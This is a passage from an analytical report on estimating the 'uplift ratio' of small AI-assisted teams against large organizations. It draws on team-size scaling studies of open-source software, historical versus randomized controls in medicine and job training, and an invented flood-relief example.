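The relation between performance and headcount introduced at the start also works when the two teams differ in size. If an AI-assisted team produces R times as much as n unassisted people, the number of unassisted people who would match it is

$$N=n\,R^{1/\beta}.$$

If eight unassisted people are the reference and five people with AI produce ten times as much, the result depends heavily on the scaling exponent β:

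| β | Output after doubling the team | Unassisted people needed | Uplift ratio for a team of five |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 215 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 80 | 16 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 times | 47 | 9 |

Stronger diminishing returns raise the number of people the AI appears to replace, because each added person contributes less and a given output therefore takes more people to reach. At β = 0.7, four doublings take the team from 8 people to 128 but multiply its output by only seven. Reaching ten times the original output would take another 87 people.

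The five people and their AI do the same work in all three rows, but the AI looks more impressive the worse people are at working in large groups. Someone who wants a high ratio therefore has a reason to quote research on how inefficient big organizations are, and a sceptic has a reason to quote research on teamwork.

### The dispute over open-source software

Both could find support in studies of open-source software, where public logs record the work of teams from two people to more than a thousand. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of active developers with the number of commits in each five-day window of a project's history. The exponent β averaged about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5.

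They suggest two explanations. One is that work triggers more work, as when one person's change exposes a fault that someone else fixes. The other is that contributions are extremely unequal, so a larger group is more likely to include one of the rare people who produce an enormous amount.

Neither explanation applies easily to a paid organization. Employees each work roughly 40 hours a week, which limits how far one can outproduce another, whereas volunteers can give ten minutes or eighty hours. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a busy week before a release may draw in more developers and make each of them do more.

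A team led by Ingo Scholtes then reported the opposite from 58 projects. As Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, summarize the results, commits per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75, and the amount of text changed per member fell to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grew with β at only 0.25 or 0.14. (Maillart and Sornette were defending their own earlier finding, but they give these figures without disputing the arithmetic.)

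Scholtes's team counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a member, even if that person did nothing in the week they measured. When they divided output by the people active that week instead, commits per person fell more slowly, in proportion to team size raised to the power −0.24. Doubling the team cut output by about 41% per listed member but only about 15% per active developer, so most of the apparent inefficiency came from counting inactive members.

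The definition of a member can reverse the result. Suppose a project lists ten people. In a quiet week two of them make 4 changes, and in a busy week eight of them make 32. Four times as many active people produce eight times as much, so β is 1.5. A year later the list has grown to 40, mostly by adding occasional contributors, and average weekly output has risen from 18 changes to 27. Four times as many listed people produce 1.5 times as much, so β is about 0.3.

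Maillart and Sornette blamed the choice of projects. Scholtes's team had selected popular projects with more than 50 developers, while most of the 164 in the earlier study had fewer, and its authors had already found that β declines as projects grow. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each team's method to the other's projects. They counted how many projects showed more than proportional growth:

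| Method | 2014 study's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 study's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method changes the answer far more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a problem with each method. The 2014 study had apparently discarded every period in which the slope was not clearly different from zero, which removed many of the low values. Without that filter, 42 of Scholtes's 58 projects, rather than 55, showed more than proportional growth. Scholtes's method included each project's first days online, when one or two people often upload code that a larger group wrote earlier, which makes tiny teams look extraordinarily productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of the 2014 study's projects with more than proportional growth from 29 to 65 of the 150 that still had enough data.

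Even with both corrections, one method finds more than proportional growth in about 85% of all the projects and the other in about 37%. Differences in how the studies measured output probably explain less of this gap. The 2014 study turned out to have counted edited files rather than commits, and Scholtes's team counted changed characters, but *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) found that most such measures rise and fall together when averaged over a team.

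Gote and colleagues sampled 201 projects evenly across team sizes. Doubling a team reduced output per member by 22% to 30%, which puts β between 0.64 and 0.49. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis with four different software tools and found lower productivity in larger teams with all of them. A fault in one tool is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although all four analysed projects from the same collection.

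The 22% and 30% figures apply if each person still edits the code of the same number of colleagues and the same share of the code they edit belongs to others. People in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, so actually doubling a team's size could have a different effect. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity.

A much larger data set complicates the findings for small groups. Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, examined the activity of about two million GitHub users and 700,000 Wikipedia editors during the first three months of each project or page. Output grew faster than group size in small groups and levelled off in larger ones. On GitHub, they counted only people who could change the code directly, in groups of up to 20.

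They also found that people who belonged to several groups did more in the larger ones, so a few unusually productive people do not explain the result. But a person who works harder on one project may be neglecting another, and an organization that needs 500 people's labour can't get it by shifting effort between projects. People may also put their time into the projects that matter most, which attract more collaborators.

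Boehm's cost model, the formula that overpriced the Bun port, contains a scaling exponent too. In his equations a program's size grows as labour to the power 1/b and the project's duration grows as labour to the power c. Dividing size by duration gives monthly output, and dividing labour by duration gives team size, so

$$\beta=\frac{1/b-c}{1-c}.$$

This is 0.92 for his organic projects and 0.75 for embedded ones. These estimates can be compared by asking how many people would match ten times the output of eight:

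| Source of β | β | Unassisted people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sornette and colleagues | 1.33 | 45 |
| Output proportional to headcount | 1 | 80 |
| Boehm, organic | 0.92 | 97 |
| Boehm, embedded | 0.75 | 169 |
| Gote and colleagues, 22% loss per doubling | 0.64 | 290 |
| Gote and colleagues, 30% loss per doubling | 0.49 | 918 |
| Scholtes's team, commits | 0.25 | 80,000 |
| Scholtes's team, text changed | 0.14 | over 100 million |

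The last two rows are absurd as staffing estimates because they assume that the organization would fill up with people who rarely work. The first row doesn't suit large headcounts either, because Maillart and Sornette conclude that output grows faster than headcount only up to 30 to 50 people working at once. For software organizations in the hundreds, a β between about 0.5 and 1 seems defensible, which still leaves a range of 80 to 800 people.

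### Why β does not carry over between tasks

An exponent measured on software may be wrong for a headquarters or a mapping team. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested how much the task matters by varying only its difficulty. They had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to rooms, and the harder versions had more students, rooms and restrictions. They chose at random who worked in a group and who worked alone.

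Groups were more efficient than the most efficient of the same number of people working separately on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones. On simple versions, the losses from working together outweighed the gains. The gains began to outweigh the losses at some intermediate level of complexity.

So even two versions of one puzzle can differ in whether adding people helps, and a real operation mixes many kinds of work. Sorting a pile of tweets splits easily among strangers, but working out which village a blurred photograph shows may go faster when two people compare notes. A single β for the whole operation averages over these tasks, and that average changes if the large organization divides its time among them differently than the small team does.

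AI can also change the mix of work that people do. If it takes over the easily divided work, the human baseline for the whole job still has to include that work, with its own β. Estimating the headcount for each task and adding up the results would handle this better than a single exponent, but the total would also have to include the labour of fitting the parts together.

### Beyond the largest team tested

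Even with the right task, a good estimate of β from teams of up to 32 doesn't account for effects that appear only as a team grows to 500, almost 16 times that size.

One change is the need for managers. Thirty-two people form 496 possible pairs and can share a chat room, as the crisis mappers did. Five hundred people form 124,750 pairs, so they need supervisors. If one manager can look after eight people, 500 workers need 63 supervisors, eight managers above them and a director, for a total of 572. The 72 extra salaries are a modest cost. Delays and misunderstandings between the three layers of managers may do more harm, and we can't measure how much by studying teams without managers. But a good structure can make people more productive than they were in a crowded chat room. Mao and colleagues note that the Standby Task Force began as one undifferentiated team and later split into specialized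 ones, a change its members reportedly found helpful.

Specialists tend to make large organizations more capable than the curve predicts. If one person in 100 can read a language that appears in many of the reports, a random team of eight has an 8% chance of including a reader, and a team of 32 has a 28% chance. A group of 500 almost certainly has one. Extrapolating from teams without a reader would overstate how many people the job needs and make U too high. A sensible small team would recruit a reader deliberately, but it can't do that for thirty different specialities.

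Some work requires a minimum number of people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing a single post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Suppose an operation needs 20 people just to stay open, and each additional person adds one unit of output. A team of 24 produces 4 units and a team of 32 produces 12. Fitting a power law to these two points gives a β of 3.8. If an AI-assisted team then produced 480 units, the fitted formula would put its output equal to that of 84 people, when matching it would actually take 500.

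Here the error makes AI look about six times less useful than it is. The researcher couldn't detect the error from the fit, because a power law can fit any two points perfectly. Testing a third team size would expose it. At 28 people, the fitted curve predicts 7.2 units and the real team produces 8, a small gap that repeated trials could detect.

### Which sizes to test

Uncertainty about β matters more the further the AI-assisted team is ahead of the people actually tested. If a study finds that β lies between 0.5 and 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.7, then starting from eight people gives:

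| Output relative to eight people | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 17 | 22 | 32 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 103 | 215 | 800 | 7.7 |
| 100 times | 1,334 | 5,757 | 80,000 | 60 |

The range at 100 times the team size is the square of the range at 10 times, because the formula applies the same uncertain step twice. A study that is precise about the teams it tested can therefore be nearly useless for a claim about thousands of people.

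A wide range of team sizes improves the estimate of β more than a large number of participants does. Suppose the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 among teams of equal size, as in the earlier example of whole organizations. With ten teams each of 8, 16 and 32 people, or 560 people in total, the 95% confidence interval for β is about ±0.32. Changing the sizes to 2, 8 and 32 narrows it to about ±0.16 with only 420 people.

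Results from very small teams may be misleading, though, if growth is faster among the first ten members than later, as Murić and colleagues found. Teams of 8, 32 and 128 would give the same precision and start from a more relevant size. Ten teams of each size would require 1,680 people, and paying each of them the crisis mappers' top rate of $15 for an hour would cost about $25,000.

Those three sizes also allow a direct test of the extrapolation. The researcher can fit the curve to teams of 8 and 32, write down what it predicts for 128, and only then run the largest teams. The increase from 32 to 128 is fourfold, about the same as the increase from 128 to 500. If the prediction fails at 128, nobody should use the curve for 500. If it succeeds, the estimate for 500 is more believable, although a new layer of management could still make it wrong.

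The largest teams would need practice before the measurement, as RAND's crews did. Mao and colleagues suspect that an hour was too short even for their teams to develop a useful division of labour. If this hurts large teams more than small ones, a one-hour test makes β too low, which makes both the extrapolated organization and the uplift credited to AI too large.

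## How wrong historical comparison groups have been: medicine and job training

Nobody can check an extrapolation to 500 people, or an old staff list, against the large unassisted organization it stands in for, because that organization never existed. In medicine and job training, however, researchers have had both an external baseline and a randomized control group for the same question, so they could measure how much the two differed.

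### Six therapies and 106 trials

In a *historically controlled trial*, doctors give every patient the new treatment and compare the results with records of earlier patients. *Randomized Versus Historical Controls* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six therapies that had been tested both this way and in randomized trials, covering 56 historically controlled trials and 50 randomized ones. Patients given the new therapy did better than the comparison group in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%).

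Small randomized trials can miss a real benefit, so the 20% is probably too low. But Sacks and colleagues also found that the therapies looked better in the historical trials mainly because controls from old records did worse than randomly assigned controls. People who received a given therapy did about equally well in both kinds of trial. Matching the patients or adjusting for known differences hardly helped, since 21 of 24 historical comparisons still favored the new therapy.

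Those figures count verdicts, but *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups* measures the size of the error for cancer. It pairs 43 randomized control groups with historical ones that had the same disease, stage and length of follow-up. Survival, or survival without relapse, differed by more than 10 percentage points in 18 of the pairs, by more than 20 in nine and by more than 30 in two. The randomized controls did better in 17 of those 18 pairs. If 60% of today's patients survive with or without a useless drug, and 45% survived in the old records, comparing the two will make the drug seem to save 15 patients in every 100.

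Changes over time explain some of this. Nursing, surgery and supportive drugs improve, and doctors find diseases sooner. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* raised this problem in the 1970s. If doctors find a tumour six months earlier, the patient lives six months longer after diagnosis even if the treatment does nothing.

Sacks and colleagues blamed patient selection. In a randomized trial, both groups consist of patients well enough to take the treatment, while old records also include patients whom no trial would have accepted. Even within a trial, doctors can influence which treatment a patient gets. According to *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, the two groups differed on at least one known risk factor in 14% of randomized trials where recruiters could not tell which treatment came next, 27% of randomized trials without that safeguard,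 and 58% of nonrandomized trials.

Other reviews found less bias. Colditz, Miller and Mosteller (1989), in *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy*, analyzed 113 reports and found that the average gain from new therapies was much the same under most designs. The exception was nonrandomized trials with sequential assignment, which favored the new therapy. But the reports covered many therapies, so this comparison is less direct than one that holds the therapy fixed. Howick and Mebius (2014), in *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox*, cite a 2011 review that found no average difference between well and poorly randomized trials. A poorly randomized trial still has a control group from the same year, though, so that result is of little use for judging old records.

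Any randomized trial offers an easy way to test a historical baseline. To decide how many patients to recruit, researchers forecast how the control group will do, usually from past results. In *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) compared those forecasts with the actual outcomes in trials of children's cancers and concluded that historical comparisons favor the new treatment. Anyone running a trial of whole organizations, even a small one, could write down such a forecast before it starts.

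### Replacing a control group with survey data

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs and counselling to Americans who had great trouble finding work. A random draw decided which applicants got a place. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used the draw to work out the program's true effect, which was to raise later earnings by $886 a year for men and $851 for women on welfare, in 1982 dollars.

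LaLonde then set the real control group aside and put people from two national surveys in its place, as an economist without an experiment would have done. One was the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The other was the Current Population Survey (CPS), linked to Social Security records. He also tried smaller groups from each survey whose members resembled the trainees more closely. Dividing the trainees' later earnings by each group's gives ratios like those in the earlier sections:

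| Comparison group | Later earnings | Trainees' earnings ÷ group's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men, randomized controls | $5,090 | 1.17 |
| Men, PSID household heads | $21,542 | 0.28 |
| Men, CPS | $14,846 | 0.40 |
| Men, CPS, jobless and poor | $7,277 | 0.82 |
| Women, randomized controls | $3,819 | 1.22 |
| Women, PSID household heads | $8,016 | 0.58 |
| Women, PSID, on welfare and jobless | $1,602 | 2.92 |

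Even for an outcome as simple as a year's earnings, the highest substitute baseline is 4.2 times the randomized one, and the lowest is 0.42 times.

An economist would not have stopped at the raw comparison, and LaLonde tried seven methods. With the PSID men, the plain difference in earnings put the program's effect at −$15,578. Controlling for age, schooling and race brought it to −$8,067. Comparing earnings growth instead gave +$425, and also adjusting for age gave −$749. Using every available variable gave −$1,228. Across all six substitute groups of men, 30 of the 42 estimates had the wrong sign. Many of the adjusted estimates had standard errors of $500 to $1,000, so chance accounts for some of the scatter. The estimates for women ranged from −$3,363 to +$3,578.

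LaLonde's figures also show how misleading it would have been to use the trainees' own earlier earnings as the baseline, as the software company did with its previous year's output. The women's earnings rose by $3,775 between 1975 and 1979, but those of the randomized controls rose by $2,942 without the program. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the program's effect more than fourfold for women, and by a factor of 3.3 for men. People tend to apply for such programs when they are out of work, and many would have found jobs anyway. Similarly, a company that adopts AI after a bad year may have recovered without it.

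The last row of the table is the most worrying case. The 118 women in that group had nearly the same earnings as the trainees in 1975, and much the same schooling and marital status. Every method gave about the same answer, and the group passed every test LaLonde could apply without the experiment. Yet the estimates were around $3,000, about 3.5 times the true effect. These women were visibly older, averaging 41 compared with 34 for the randomized controls, but the estimate remained near $3,000 after controlling for age.

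### When adjustment worked

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed LaLonde's data with a method that discards most of the survey. They estimated each person's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with those characteristics was in the program rather than in the survey, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. A married man of 45 with a steady job, for example, was excluded because nobody like him was in the program.

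Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reassess this work and what followed. Like most current methods, it aims at the quantity

$$E[Y\mid W=1]-E\{\,E[Y\mid W=0,\,X]\mid W=1\,\},$$

where Y is later earnings, W is 1 for trainees and 0 for survey members, and X is the list of known characteristics. The first term is the trainees' average. The second is what survey members with the trainees' characteristics earned.

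Dehejia and Wahba studied 185 trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The experimental estimate of the program's effect on their earnings was $1,794. An unadjusted comparison with the CPS men gives −$8,497, but the matched estimates came close to the experimental figure. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied that this success did not extend to LaLonde's original sample of men. Imbens and Xu find the same with newer methods, whose estimates for that sample agree with one another but are mostly negative. They conclude that the pairing of the 185 trainees with the CPS was unusually lucky.

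The formula gives the true effect only if two conditions hold. The first, which economists call *overlap*, is that every kind of trainee must have counterparts in the survey. Researchers can check this and drop people who have no match. The second, *unconfoundedness*, is that among people with the same known characteristics, being in the program must be unrelated to what they would have earned without it. No test can establish that this second condition holds.

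A *placebo test* can cast doubt on it, however. The researcher estimates the program's "effect" on something the program cannot have changed, such as earnings before it began. When Imbens and Xu did this with 1975 earnings, every method that used survey data gave a large negative effect, including the methods that had come close to $1,794. An economist without the experiment would therefore have had good reason to distrust even the estimates that were nearly correct.

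They also describe data that pass a placebo test. In a study of Massachusetts lottery players, researchers had six years of earnings from before each win. Those earnings captured most of what distinguished big winners from small ones, and the placebo effects were close to zero. Having a long record from before the change seems to matter more than the sophistication of the statistical method.

Evaluators can run placebo tests on organizations too. Boehm's formula would fail such a test on Sumner's first version of Bun, because it would show a large "AI effect" in code he wrote by hand.

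### What medicine asks of a historical control

Stuart Pocock, a medical statistician, proposed in 1976 that trials could combine a randomized control group with a historical one. He set six conditions for the historical group:

1. Its members received the same precisely defined standard treatment as the randomized controls.
2. They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements.
3. The researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way.
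4. Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution.
5. The same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the two control groups would fare differently.

The 2003 targeting cell fails at least three of these conditions as a baseline for the Army's exercise, because it was two decades old, it belonged to another service, and nobody published a common measure of performance. The software company in He and colleagues' study comes closer to meeting them, because its earlier developers worked for the same firm and on much of the same code. But it fails the sixth condition, since management had meanwhile ordered everyone to double their output.

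The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) covers trials that rely entirely on outside patients for comparison. It is a non-binding draft, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version for 2026. The draft asks companies to settle the whole protocol before the trial begins, including the external group and the method of analysis, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*. Most headcounts for small AI-assisted teams seem to have been produced in the opposite order, with the comparison chosen after the work was done. GMP News' *FDA Guidance about Considerations for the Design and Conduct* says past records suit diseases that have a well-known course and do not improve without treatment.

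A regulator can agree to a comparison group in advance and later change its position. BioSpace's *FDA Reversals in Rare Disease Space Highlight Confusion Around External Controls* (2026) describes how the FDA accepted past patient records in 2024 as the main comparison for uniQure's Huntington's disease therapy. In late 2025 the agency asked instead for a new trial in which the controls have sham surgery.

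A newer FDA draft, from June 2026, would allow outside data to support a single well-controlled trial. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, this data can come from patient registries and records of a disease's natural course. For comparing AI-assisted teams with large organizations, the equivalent would be one modest experiment supported by old records.

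### Borrowing from the past

Pocock's combination of old and new controls is now called *borrowing*. The notice reposted by the American Economic Association shows that the 2023 draft does not cover it. But in January 2026 FDA issued a draft on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new data. Companies have to justify how they use the earlier data and show that it will not bias the results, according to HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

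In the simplest version, each historical case counts as a fraction w of a concurrent one. With n concurrent controls averaging y and n′ historical ones averaging y′, the combined baseline is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{n\,y+w\,n'\,y'}{n+w\,n'}.$$

A weight of 0 ignores the old data, and a weight of 1 counts old cases as much as new ones. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that old data make a trial more powerful when they agree with the current controls, but produce bias and false positives when they don't. Its method ties the weight to the probability that the old and current controls are equivalent.

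Suppose an evaluator can afford three unassisted organizations and has records of 30 older ones. Typical output is 100 units for the first three and 60 for the older 30, while an AI-assisted organization of the same size produces 1,000. As in the earlier example, the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the formula averages these logarithms. If "equivalent" means within a factor of 1.25, the probability that the two unassisted groups are equivalent is about 0.16.

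| Weight on the old records | Organizations they count for | Combined baseline | Gain credited to AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 4.9 | 73 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 63 | 15.9 |

Borrowing at a weight of 0.16 narrows the margin of error on the baseline from a factor of about 1.8 to 1.4. But if the right baseline is 100, borrowing also moves the estimate further from it.

A stricter approach is to use the old data only if they pass a test of equivalence with the concurrent data. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* describes such a design and recommends first screening the records for comparable patients and good data. In the example, the old data could never pass a standard version of the test with only three concurrent organizations, even if the two averages matched exactly, because three results leave too much uncertainty to establish a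 match. Passing would take about 25 unassisted organizations, and an evaluator who could recruit that many would have little need for the old records.

### How far the comparison with organizations goes

Organizations change over time, as patient care does. If ordinary tools and methods raise output per person by 3% a year, a baseline from 20 years ago is too low by a factor of 1.8, and the whole gap is counted as uplift from AI. Selection is a problem here too, as with the early adopters in He and colleagues' study and with Medvi, which drew press attention.

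One job training comparison measured earnings differently for its two groups. The trainees reported their earnings in interviews, while earnings for the men in the Current Population Survey (CPS) came from Social Security records, which include earnings only up to a ceiling that 21% of those men had reached. Comparing a small team with a large organization creates the same problem if missions are counted for one and targets for the other, or commits for one and releases for the other.

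The methods that sometimes corrected the estimates from LaLonde's data are much harder to apply to organizations, because there are so few organizations to compare. He could choose among 15,992 men in a single survey. A company like Medvi has perhaps half a dozen close rivals, and they differ from it in more ways than there are rivals, so matching on ten characteristics would leave no matches. Adding less similar firms gains little precision. With five AI-assisted teams, going from five comparison teams to 5,000 narrows the margin of error by only 29%, and most of the 5,000 would be bad matches.

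Organizations also lack a standard outcome, whereas doctors in different decades agree on who survived. A well-known exception to the case against old records relies on that agreement. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) write in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that historical controls may be enough to show the benefit of a new treatment if it cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Claims about AI-assisted teams often involve effects that large, and an uplift ratio of 100 would still be about 24 after an error as big as the worst in LaLonde's table. But studies of patients don't have to settle whom to count, and changing that choice alone cut the ratio for the Maven exercise by a factor of nearly 80.

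Survival rates cannot exceed 100%, which also limits how far a baseline can be too low. If half the patients in the old records survived, the true rate for today's controls can be at most twice as high. Headcounts have no fixed maximum, so estimates for organizations could be wrong by a larger factor than those in medicine.

Peto, Pike and colleagues recommend another use of old results that would suit a small trial of organizations. When a new treatment beats its randomized controls, they compare those controls with earlier patients. If the controls did much worse than usual, the apparent benefit is probably a fluke. Three unassisted organizations might all happen to be badly run, and an evaluator might notice this by comparing them with 30 older ones, even if the older records are imperfect.

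## What the cases share, and how to combine several baselines

The baselines in the earlier sections differ in how far off they can be and in which direction. In the table, "measured" means someone compared the baseline with actual human performance or a randomized control group. "Argued" means the direction follows from reasoning about the case.

| Baseline | What it measures | Usual effect on the uplift ratio | Size of error or disagreement in the cases | Best check |
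|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational records | People present at a past operation | Up (argued) | Nearly 80-fold, from who counts as the 2003 targeting staff | Shift rosters and logs of who worked on what |
| Company statistics | Revenue per employee | Up (argued) | 30- to 80-fold, from leaving out the medical providers behind Medvi | Suppliers' staff counted on both sides |
| Cost models | Labour that a formula predicts from a program's size | Up (measured on one port) | 1.7- to 7-fold for fish | The same formula applied to a finished human project |
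| An organization's own past | The same organization before AI | Up (measured in job training) | 3- to 4-fold in job training, perhaps 1.4-fold at a software company | Units that get the tool later |
| Expert estimates | What people believe the job would take | Either way (measured) | 1.5-fold too high in METR's first trial, 2.3-fold too low for fish | Timing people on a random sample of tasks |
| Recorded games and contests | Choices or scores of earlier teams | Up (argued) | 2-fold, from counting inactive contest teams | New problems for both sides |
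| Small teams scaled up | The same job at a smaller size | Either way (argued) | 10-fold between plausible scaling exponents | A prediction for a larger team, then a test of it |

Most of the large disagreements come from deciding who did the work. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the groups that could count as Blue's planning staff ranged from 55 people to 13,500. The next largest source of disagreement is the choice of output. In Demirer and colleagues' study, ten developers with AI matched 173 without it in lines of code, but only 13 in releases. By comparison, a trial with ten organizations in each arm would be off by a factor of about 1.6 by chance.

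The errors in ordinary cases are probably smaller, since Maven and Medvi drew attention partly because their ratios were so large.

### Baselines that fail for different reasons

An old record describes a real organization that did a somewhat different job. In a small trial, an unassisted team does the right job under today's conditions, but with eight people instead of 200. These problems are mostly unrelated, so a record and a small trial together are more informative than two records would be.

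Epidemiologists call combining baselines this way *triangulation*. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) recommend using at least two approaches to the same question whose main biases have unrelated sources. They also recommend stating the expected direction of each bias and, ideally, including approaches with opposite biases. If one baseline can only overstate the ratio, another can only understate it, and both give about 10, the true ratio must be close to 10.

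Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical methods applied to the same data as triangulation, because any fault in the data affects all of them. LaLonde's seven methods for comparing trainees with one group of survey members would therefore count as one approach. Similarly, Boehm's formula and the estimate scaled up from the fish port both use the number of lines in Bun. If the old code was longer than it needed to be, both estimates are too high, and their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

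### A procedure

An evaluator who wants to judge a small AI-assisted team against a large organization could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the output, the deadline and the quality standard before seeing any results.
2. Write down who counts as having done the work, with one rule for both sides.
3. Draw lots to form small teams with and without AI, and give them all the same job.
4. Have judges score the output without knowing who produced it.
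5. Find an external baseline for a team of that same small size, and compare it with the unassisted teams to measure its error.
6. Scale up using at least two baselines whose likely errors have different causes.
7. Report a range, and name the assumption that moves it most.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) likewise recommends choosing the approaches in advance so that they complement one another. An evaluator who looks for a second baseline only after seeing the first result may stop looking once they find one that agrees.

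Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, describe a way to find faults in an external baseline. They first define the question they want to answer, then write a short protocol for an ideal version of each existing study. Comparing the real study with its ideal version reveals faults in how the researchers carried it out. Comparing the ideal version with the question shows how relevant the study is, which they recommend judging without knowing its results. For example, an ideal record of the 2003 operations center would have complete rosters, but it would still describe an air campaign rather than an Army exercise.

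Researchers disagree about what a small randomized comparison should try to show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict threshold for new causal claims, requiring a result so extreme that one at least as extreme would occur less than 0.5% of the time if AI made no difference. After piloting their laboratory trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

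A headcount ratio can't be calculated from descriptions without numbers. But an observer in the room may notice people the staff list leaves out, such as the engineers who sat with soldiers during the Maven exercise. Because the ratio depends so much on who is counted, the observer's notes could change it more than a larger sample would.

### Relief supplies after a flood

Every number in this example is invented. Six people with AI coordinate relief supplies in a simulated flood. In a week they log 600 requests as filled, the same number that a relief agency with 200 staff logged in a week of a real flood eight years earlier. Someone comparing only these totals would conclude that six people did the work of 200, a ratio of about 33.

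To check this, evaluators randomly assign 84 volunteers to six AI-assisted teams of six and six unassisted teams of eight. A typical assisted team logs 600 requests, and a typical unassisted team logs 100. Under the extrapolation formula used for the crisis-mapping teams, with a scaling exponent between 0.5 and 1, matching 600 requests would take 48 to 288 unassisted people, so the ratio of unassisted to assisted people is between 8 and 48.

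The evaluators next apply the same rule about who counts to both sides. Each AI-assisted team had two engineers who worked on the system all week, and counting them brings the team to eight people. Of the agency's 200 people, 100 were drivers, warehouse workers and fundraisers, whose jobs the exercise left out. Another 60 clearly coordinated supplies, and the remaining 40 had job titles that could fit either group. The agency therefore had between 60 and 100 coordinators.

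Then judges check whether the right goods would have reached the right place within two days. They accept 480 of the assisted team's 600 requests and 96 of the unassisted team's 100. They estimate from a sample of the old files that about 320 of the agency's 600 met the same standard.

One of the agency's district offices, with eight coordinators, filled 64 requests to this standard in the same week. The unassisted teams of eight filled 96, or 1.5 times as many, perhaps because ordinary software has improved or because a simulated flood is easier. If the whole agency would also fill 1.5 times as many today, it would fill 480 requests, the same number as the AI-assisted team.

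| Stage | Ratio from the agency record | Ratio from teams of eight |
|---|---:|---:|
| As first recorded | 33 | 8–48 |
| Same boundary on both sides | 7.5–12.5 | 6–36 |
| Only requests that met the standard | 11–19 | 5–25 |
| Record corrected by its error at eight people | 7.5–12.5 | 5–25 |
| With an allowance for chance | 5–21 | 3.6–48 |

(The third row assumes that the agency's output would grow in proportion to its staff.)

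The last row uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.25 for the natural logarithm of output among similar teams. With six teams on each side, the fivefold difference in output is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way. Scaling up with an exponent of 0.5 increases this uncertainty, because the formula squares the output ratio and therefore the error factor.

For the agency column, the evaluators can take the exponent from the agency's record. Output was five times as high with 60 to 100 coordinators as with eight, which puts the exponent between 0.64 and 0.80. The exponent in the other column comes mainly from studies of software. The two columns are not fully independent, because both use the results of the small teams, and an unlucky draw of volunteers would shift both.

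The evaluators could report a ratio of 5 to 21 if they assume that a present-day organization's output would grow with headcount as the old agency's did. Without that assumption, the range widens to 3.6 to 48, which includes the headline figure of 33. The result therefore depends most on how output grows with headcount. If the evaluators had money for a larger trial, they should probably spend it on unassisted teams of 32 rather than on more teams with AI.

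### Reporting what the data allow

The 40 people with unclear job titles are a small example of a common problem. An evaluator could assume that they resemble the other 160 staff, of whom 60 were coordinators, and add 15 of them to get a neat total of 75. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that assumptions of this kind are rarely credible in records that nobody collected as part of an experiment. He recommends starting with a *bound*, the full range of answers consistent with the data and the assumptions that researchers can defend:

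$$\frac{60}{200}\le\text{share who coordinated}\le\frac{60+40}{200}.$$

The width of the bound is 40/200, the share of people whose work is unknown. Better information about those 40 people would narrow it, but sampling more staff from the same files wouldn't if the job titles were just as vague.

Stronger assumptions can narrow a range, but Manski warns that they make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He therefore suggests showing first what follows from weak assumptions, then what each stronger one adds. For the relief teams, this means reporting both ranges, 3.6 to 48 and 5 to 21, and the assumption that narrows the first to the second.

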